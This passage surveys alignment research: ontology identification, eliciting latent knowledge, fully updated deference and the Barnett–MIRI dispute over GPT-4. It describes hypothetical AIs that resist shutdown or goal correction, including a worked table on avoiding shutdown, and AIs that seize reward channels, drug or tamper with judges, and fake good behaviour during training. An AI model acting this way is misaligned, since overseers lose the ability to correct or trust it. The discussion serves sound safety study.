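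Then the agent sees the experiments that led physicists to the nucleus. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons. The agent can't, because none of its hypotheses include protons. Its simplest hypothesis that still predicts the webcam data is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent will therefore try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer. It will place no value on the diamonds we know, and Arbital does not predict what it would do to them.

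In Soares's version, the agent believes in nuclear physics, but the result is no better. If the agent gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9999%, its scoring rule finds no type-6 objects under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis adds zero to the score of every action. The agent's choices then depend entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere undetected.

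Today's programmers know about nuclei and would not make this particular mistake. But Arbital notes that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and that something else may lie underneath them. It adds that an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, which would also break the link between its goal and its model.

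Repairing the link can also raise questions that the original goal didn't settle. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't cover that difference. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we think of minds as made of parts, only some of which a chimpanzee has.

### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

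Peter de Blanc introduced the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011). He noted that an agent can avoid it if its goal concerns only its own percepts, which don't change when its model of physics does. AIXI has such a goal. But Soares expected a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind to behave as intended only until it could seize control of its reward channel.

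Another approach is to translate outcomes in the new model into outcomes in the old one. For each new outcome ω, a map φ picks the old outcomes that best represent it, with probabilities if there are several. The new score is the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities: U_new(ω) = E[U_old(φ(ω))]. The difficulty is in defining φ, because someone still has to say why a nucleus with six protons is the best match for a type-6 object. Arbital knew of no formula that would give the common-sense answer.

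The remaining proposals try to make the AI's model easier to search. One would restrict its hypotheses to networks of causes and effects, so that a goal could refer to "the cause of this picture of a diamond". Such a network can still represent nearly any computation, so the best one might simulate some other program, in which the diamonds would be as hard to find as before.

If programmers understood the AI's model well enough, they could describe what to look for in it, such as things that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. This requires a good guess about how the AI will represent carbon. Programmers could instead define diamonds as whatever causes the labelled pictures of diamonds. Arbital mentions a risk with this approach called "Christiano's hack", after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Distant superintelligences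 could decide to simulate many AIs in exactly this AI's position. If the AI couldn't tell itself apart from the simulated ones, the most probable cause of its pictures would be whatever the superintelligences wanted it to be.

Asking the programmers would settle many ambiguities, but the AI first has to identify the programmers in its model of the world. If its goal describes them as beings made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it faces the diamond problem again.

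People manage this by thinking at several levels at once. An engineer thinks of an aeroplane as having wings when considering lift, and as made of atoms when considering corrosion. A goal could perhaps be defined at the level where diamonds appear and survive changes at lower levels. When Arbital's page was written, nobody had proposed how to do probability theory with a multi-level representation of this kind, even given infinite computing power. The page nonetheless described ontology identification as one of the difficulties more likely to go away in practice, at least for a limited AI whose representation changes slowly enough for programmers to keep up.

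### Does the difficulty come from the example?

A commenter under Arbital's page doubted that the problem was real in this form. The commenter argued that the serious proposals for specifying values are indirect, defining what the AI should do in terms of its perceptions and never naming an object in a fixed ontology. If the AI adopts a new theory of physics, the process that first taught it what "programmer" refers to can teach it again. More probably, its beliefs about the word will change along with its beliefs about the world. The commenter thought that diamonds are so easy to define that they tempt people to write out a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, an approach that obviously fails for real values and almost as obviously fails for diamonds.

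Six months later the commenter still thought this was a serious concern, and said Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. The commenter also said that people at MIRI, when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification that the commenter had never seen worked out in public. The archived thread contains no reply. Christiano made a related but milder point in a signed comment under Yudkowsky's page. He doubted that maximising diamond is much easier than maximising what we really care about.

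The objection seems right about hard-coded ontologies, and Soares had already moved partly towards that view. He suggested that an AI could use its methods for inferring the world from sense data to infer what its labels refer to as well, and do so again whenever its model improved. But a goal defined through perceptions must still be tied to the thing that caused them, or the agent will settle for a picture of a strawberry. The commenter accepted that there is "some real problem" about getting agents to care about things in the world. It is still disputed whether a revolution in physics is a good way to study that problem.

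Later work has mostly set aside the case where the AI's model of the world changes radically. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that runs a building designed to protect a diamond. The owners watch through cameras, and the AI may know that someone has tampered with them. The problem is to get the AI to report what it knows rather than what the cameras show, even though its model may describe the room in terms that match nothing in ours.

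*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, works through a small example. The game is a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires 0.1% of the time. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A in 0.0001% of timesteps, but the scientists see this in 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like.

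They then train a model to predict the sensors, and search inside it for the reason the two readings go together, which is that five cells sometimes form a glider and nothing blocks its path. In a new case, they check whether those events happened in the model. If B fired for some other reason, the method flags the case. ARC hopes to treat strawberries the same way. A strawberry's shape, red colour, seeds and flavour tend to occur together, and a plan would count as delivering a strawberry if it produced all of them through their usual common cause. A convincing fake would produce them through a different cause.

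This method addresses the camera problem more directly than anything on Arbital, but it has trouble with things that are genuine but unusual. For example, a "glider gun" is a pattern that emits a stream of real gliders, but the basic method would probably flag them because they didn't form in the usual way. ARC suggested looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which would leave out how the glider formed, but was not sure this would work. Without a fix of this kind, the method detects anomalies rather than gliders, which is a serious limit for a system whose main use would be finding good plans that nobody has tried.

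*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that a fully automatic method with safety guarantees may be impossible. One reader replied that people learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when the other person has understood.

### An AI that is unsure what we value

Programmers could give an AI a rule for finding out what its goal should be, instead of a finished goal. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* calls this rule a meta-utility function. The function assigns probabilities to many candidate utility functions and specifies how evidence, such as human behaviour, bears on which one is correct. Ideally, it would take a complete physical description of the universe and output V, the values we really intend. The rule could be far shorter than V, much as the phrase "whatever is in that envelope" is shorter than a long letter inside it.

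According to Arbital, every formal proposal for such a rule as of 2017 had been rejected immediately. The best-known informal proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares saw a danger in having a powerful AI work this out by searching for moral arguments that would persuade us. The most persuasive arguments might cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions, and asking people afterwards whether an argument was valid wouldn't help if it had already persuaded them.

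Uncertainty about V also seemed to offer a way to make an AI accept correction. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). You tell an AI to maximise whatever you have written on a paper hidden in an envelope. It guesses paperclips and starts making them. When you tell it that this is wrong, it stops, because you know what is on the paper and it doesn't.

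A numerical example illustrates Arbital's counterargument. Suppose an AI is developing a valley and thinks its true goal is either a reservoir, a forest or farmland. It starts on the reservoir, and its operators walk towards the shutdown button. The AI concludes that the reservoir was wrong and gives the other two goals a probability of 50% each. Outcomes are scored from 0 to 100. The operators know which goal is right but are less skilled than the AI, so they would score 70 on their own.

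| The AI's option | Score if forest is right | Score if farmland is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant forest everywhere | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Compromise between the two | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn more, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the AI shuts down willingly. In the last row, the AI can stay on, watch people for longer, and then pick the right goal 95% of the time, for an expected score of 0.95 × 100 = 95. Avoiding shutdown has a higher expected score than accepting it whenever the AI expects to learn to pick the right goal more than 70% of the time. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer to anyone, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

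People get 95 here where they would have managed 70, but they can do much worse if the programmers left what they want off the list. Suppose they want a wetland, which isn't listed. The AI studies them, decides that forest fits their behaviour best, and plants trees. It expects 95, but by the people's own standards the result might be worth 5. It will also resist any attempt to add wetland to its list, for the same reason that an AI with a fixed goal resists a new one.

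Arbital considers making the AI believe that it cannot learn the answer by watching people, but the AI deferred only because it expected people's actions to track the right answer, and if they do, it can learn from them. If no evidence could settle the matter, the AI would average the candidate goals and pursue the average as a fixed goal. We would want an AI that expects its own reasoning about its goal to go wrong, even after it has allowed for such errors. Arbital likens this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a near-perfect predictor has told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. It offers the puzzle only as a starting point for research.

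Another approach, which doesn't rely on uncertainty, gives the agent the power to reject any update to its goal without penalty. The agent chooses each action by how well things would go under its original goal if it rejected updates, but it actually accepts them. It gains nothing by blocking the operators' updates, because it plans as if those updates never take effect.

Some defenders of uncertainty accept that the AI will eventually stop deferring to us and don't see this as a problem. They think a reasoner that has correctly worked out human values from all the evidence will serve those values at least as well as our corrections would. Arbital largely agrees about that case. If updating reliably led to V, the programmers could let the AI improve itself at any speed. They disagree about whether anyone can write a starting rule that leads to V. A longer list of candidates would help with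 the wetland, but the AI also needs an account of how people fall short of their own values, or it will learn their mistakes as preferences.

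## Have language models solved the problem?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant even when their wording was loose. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. His post started a long dispute involving Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications.

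Barnett thought people were confusing two achievements. One is an AI that understands human values, in the sense that it could predict our judgements. The other is a usable function that takes a description of an outcome and outputs how good that outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide this function, because an AI that understands our values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett took value identification, as Arbital defines it, to mean building the function.

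Barnett then argued that MIRI had called it hard to specify a function that matches an ordinary person's judgement. He thought GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, since it openly distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and he expected its successors to do this about as well as people. He concluded that this part of the problem is easier than MIRI had said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that making an AI care about them had become easy.

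In a later comment, Barnett explained why the function might still help make an AI care about human values. If human values are complicated, making an AI care about them means getting something complicated into its goals. But a program can refer to an existing function in a single line, so the AI would only have to care about whatever that function returns. Another participant summarized this as code that calls GPT and asks it what's good, and Barnett accepted the summary.

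One defender of MIRI's view replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Bensinger likewise asked what we gain by asking an AI when we could already ask a person. Part of the answer is that a model works faster, so it can give far more verdicts than people can and take in much more of the context of each decision. That would matter a good deal in training, but it doesn't make the verdicts any better than a person's.

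### A wish to save your mother

Much of the dispute concerned Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Suppose it resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails. That leaves one of every 100 heads and 99 of every 100 tails, so a fair coin ends up tails 99 times out of 100.

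In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you try to save her with a pump that doesn't take instructions in English. You show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could keep adding exceptions, but you also care about her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

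Some readers thought GPT-4 had refuted "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", since it would obviously know not to blow up the building. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the story isn't about an AI and was never meant to show that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He said its point is that human values contain a lot of information, all of which would have to be included in the AI's goals. He is right that the story doesn't depict a misunderstanding, since the pump can't understand anything. Barnett, however, had cited the essay because it describes the missing information as all the judgements "you would make", which he took to mean that an ordinary person's judgement was the standard to meet.

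### What had MIRI claimed?

Barnett cites much more than that essay. Arbital describes complexity of value as a central difficulty of value identification. Soares wrote in his paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In his 2017 talk, he said the critical work lay both in learning the right objective and in connecting the AI's search to it. According to Arbital's page on deference, which Barnett also quotes, a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true values would probably solve "the whole problem".

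Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well use them, but the lack of them was never the reason nobody could build it.

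Bensinger pointed out that Arbital's three-sentence entry doesn't make clear whether "pinpointing" valuable outcomes means doing so in the AI's beliefs or in its goals. Barnett had also cited a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky described an AI built to produce smiles. That AI converses in English and hides its plans because it works out that its programmers would object to them. Bensinger read Soares's sentence about extracting preferences as being about how to connect the AI's model of a person to its goals, not about whether the AI understands that person.

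After Barnett explained that he meant a usable function, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered one an important part of the problem. That is hard to reconcile with the "whole problem" passage, although the passage is about computing our true values from a complete physical description of the universe, which is much more than giving a sensible verdict on a paragraph of text. From the record, MIRI seems to have expected understanding to come easily and specification to be hard, without saying clearly whether a human-level judge would count as a specification.

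Timing may explain some of the confusion. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become this good with language so early. Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected such ability to arrive just before general AI, too late for anyone to use it for alignment. If so, MIRI had little reason to discuss the uses of a merely human-level judge.

A year later Barnett said he had worded the post carelessly, and he restated his main point with less of the history. Around 2015, he wrote, many people writing about AI safety expected developers to give an AI a fixed goal that was slightly wrong, which the AI would then pursue to a destructive extreme. Language models don't behave like this, and usually carry out instructions the way the user intended. The original post had also said this about GPT-4, but only as part of an argument about what MIRI had claimed.

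Bensinger says the example of the broom and the cauldron was about a gap in theory: nobody could write down preferences that an AI could maximise to fill a cauldron without serious side effects. That gap remains, but a commenter observed that developers now train AI systems to do small, low-impact jobs and treat this as ordinary engineering. Any theory that implies training can't achieve this would be wrong, at least for systems like today's. MIRI's defenders can answer that these systems don't search for the highest score as the broom did, and that this kind of training will fail once an AI makes plans that people can't check.

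### Whose judgement is the standard?

"Human values" can mean the answers people give when asked what is right, or the answers they would reach after learning far more and reflecting for far longer, as in coherent extrapolated volition. A commenter who had read the whole exchange thought that Barnett was using the first meaning and MIRI the second. GPT-4 might do well by the first standard, but the second would require new moral ideas. The commenter considered producing such ideas about as demanding as original work in science, and well beyond GPT-4.

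Barnett objected that the higher standard doesn't fit MIRI's own examples, such as Mickey Mouse's broom, which didn't need superhuman moral insight. Yudkowsky had also written that by calling alignment lethally difficult, he meant that we were not on course to build a powerful AI that reliably refrains from killing everyone, not that it was difficult to match exact human values. He had advised people to build AIs for limited tasks first. Barnett also asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would really destroy the world.

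One participant answered "probably yes", because a good neighbour isn't necessarily a good judge or general, and people have had little practice at using almost unlimited power well. Another defender of MIRI thought the standard of moral insight was irrelevant. They would be satisfied with an AI that built equipment for scanning human brains and then shut itself down, which involves no difficult ethics. But they thought that even this modest target takes a lot of information to specify, and that nobody can safely let an AI practise being a superintelligence that leaves the world intact.

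Soares's position lies between these. He doesn't think ordinary people can directly name what a superintelligence should optimise, and he doubts that their answers to moral dilemmas contain it. What people would want from a strange and distant future depends on how they reflect and resolve conflicts among their wishes. He does think careful people could specify the goal indirectly, by pointing the AI at that process. But he warns against pointing the AI at a language model's imitation of the process, since small errors in how the model reflects could grow into large differences in the outcome.

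This seems to answer Barnett's argument only in part. Ordinary judgement may be enough for an AI that has a limited job and that people can stop, and in that case GPT-4 counts as progress. But a good record on everyday dilemmas is weak evidence that an AI will decide well if it is going to decide the long-term future by itself.

### Outer and inner alignment

During the dispute, Barnett described his subject as "outer alignment". Researchers introduced this term and its counterpart, "inner alignment", years after Yudkowsky's story, with machine learning in mind. Outer alignment is the match between what the developers intend and the measure that training uses, called the objective or loss function. Inner alignment is the match between that measure and whatever goal the trained model ends up with.

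The pair resembles MIRI's older division between specifying a goal and building an agent that reliably pursues it. A broom has an outer problem if its scoring function is bad, and an inner one if it learned to value carrying water. But in the older division, the programmers choose U and the search optimises it. In machine learning, they choose only how to score behaviour. The model's goal, if it has one, is a by-product of training, so a perfect scoring function doesn't guarantee a perfect goal.

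Yudkowsky rejected Barnett's use of the term. He said he hadn't invented the distinction and didn't consider it clean, especially for questions about whether some device would make alignment easier. Barnett answered that he was only using the term to describe the kind of problem in the story.

By one common definition, an objective is outer aligned if every model that does as well as possible on it, with unlimited data and perfect training, is trying to do what people want. Suppose GPT-4 scores another AI's plans, and correctly scores nearly all the plans people would think of. If it would still mistakenly give top marks to some harmful plan, a model could do perfectly on the objective by producing that plan. GPT-4's scores would then fail this definition, however sensible its answers in conversation. Barnett said only that progress on specification goes a long way towards outer alignment.

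### From good answers to good conduct

Hardly anyone in the dispute denied that GPT-4 has learned a great deal about human moral judgements. Soares recalled a conversation in late 2021 or early 2022 in which researchers from an AI company proposed testing whether language models struggle with ethical questions. He predicted that the models would handle these no worse than other questions. Since he predicted this success, it is weak evidence against his view. Bensinger adds that it doesn't show that human values are simple, since GPT-4 has learned many very complicated things.

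Whether a model reports its judgement truthfully is a separate matter. One of Barnett's supporters argued that GPT-4 isn't hiding bad intentions behind good answers, because it isn't clever enough to sustain the deception. That argument is reasonable for GPT-4 but gets weaker as models become more capable. A model could also mislead people without intending to. Soares noted that what people value is easy to confuse with what they say they value, or with what they applaud. A model trained on people's approval might consistently give the answers they applaud.

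Agreement on familiar questions doesn't guarantee agreement on strange ones. Barnett asked his critics to name a kind of moral reasoning that people can do but that models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with something like coherent extrapolated volition. He thought success would show some capacity for new moral thought, but he called the test tangential to the ability he cared about. The test is also very demanding, since few people have ever had such an idea. A fairer comparison would use cases that are new to both models and ordinary people, but many of the important ones, such as whether a frozen head is a person, have no agreed answer to score against.

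Judging is hardest when another system is searching for plans that the judge will rate highly. Suppose that 1,000 of a million possible plans are good, and that the judge approves every good plan and only one in a thousand bad ones. Even with this low error rate, it approves 999 bad plans along with the 1,000 good ones, so a plan picked at random from those it approves is about as likely to be bad as good. If the judge gives scores and some of the bad plans score highest, a search for the top score will always choose a bad plan, so the judge's mistakes lead to edge instantiation again.

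Soares expected this to happen with GPT-4's idea of morality. He thought that even if someone could get a powerful AI to pursue that idea, pushing it to an extreme wouldn't produce a good future. Yudkowsky added that a judge has to exist physically. If a person presses a button to approve each outcome, an AI whose goal is to get the button pressed could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. A software judge couldn't be drugged, but the AI could still tamper with the computer it runs on.

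Barnett was more hopeful, arguing that checking a plan is generally easier than producing it and that developers can use other AI tools without goals of their own to help with the checking. This would help most when the judge's errors are scattered and a second checker makes different ones. In the example above, an independent checker with the same error rate would reduce the number of bad plans approved from 999 to about one. But two models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes, and a search will then find the bad plans that both approve.

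Finally, an AI has to act on the judgements it can state. Barnett's restatement has evidence behind it here, since people use language models for practical work and mostly get what they meant. A commenter who disagreed with him agreed that current models care about our preferences, but said they lacked robustness, meaning that they should go on caring when they become much more powerful and shouldn't come to want human approval instead. The commenter would change their mind if developers could make models that resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around their training, without separate filters. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, training models on flawed code made them behave badly in unrelated conversations, which also suggests that good conduct can be easier to remove than knowledge of what good conduct is.

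One argument for expecting a gap between what an AI knows and how it acts is that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An AI that is wrong about chemistry will make predictions that fail, but one with bad goals can predict as well as any other AI. A critic replied that training can correct conduct just as firmly. If half of the training examples reward the right choice, a model is penalized as much for choosing wrongly as for getting its facts wrong. MIRI's defenders answered that an AI with an unrelated goal could make the right choices throughout training because it has worked out that doing so serves its goal. Training would then have no wrong choices to correct.

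Another commenter framed the point in terms of description length. Suppose training favours simpler goals, so that each extra bit needed to pick out a goal in the AI's world-model halves the chance that training produces it. If human values take 30 bits and some unwanted goal takes 20, the unwanted goal is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. A better world-model might reduce the figures to 15 and 5, but the ratio would still be 1,024. On this view, GPT-4 may not solve the problem by making human values easy to specify, because it may make other goals easier to specify too. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument also assumes that both goals do equally well in training. If the unwanted goal sometimes leads to behaviour that the developers notice and penalise, training may not produce it, even though it is simpler.

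Learning from human text may also weaken the comparison with natural selection. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them care about it directly. A language model has detailed concepts of honesty, kindness and harm before developers start to train its conduct, and that training might attach its goals to those concepts. The model's answers to moral questions would not be enough to show whether this had happened. Developers would also need to observe what it does when a bad action would help it complete its task and it has reason to think nobody will check.
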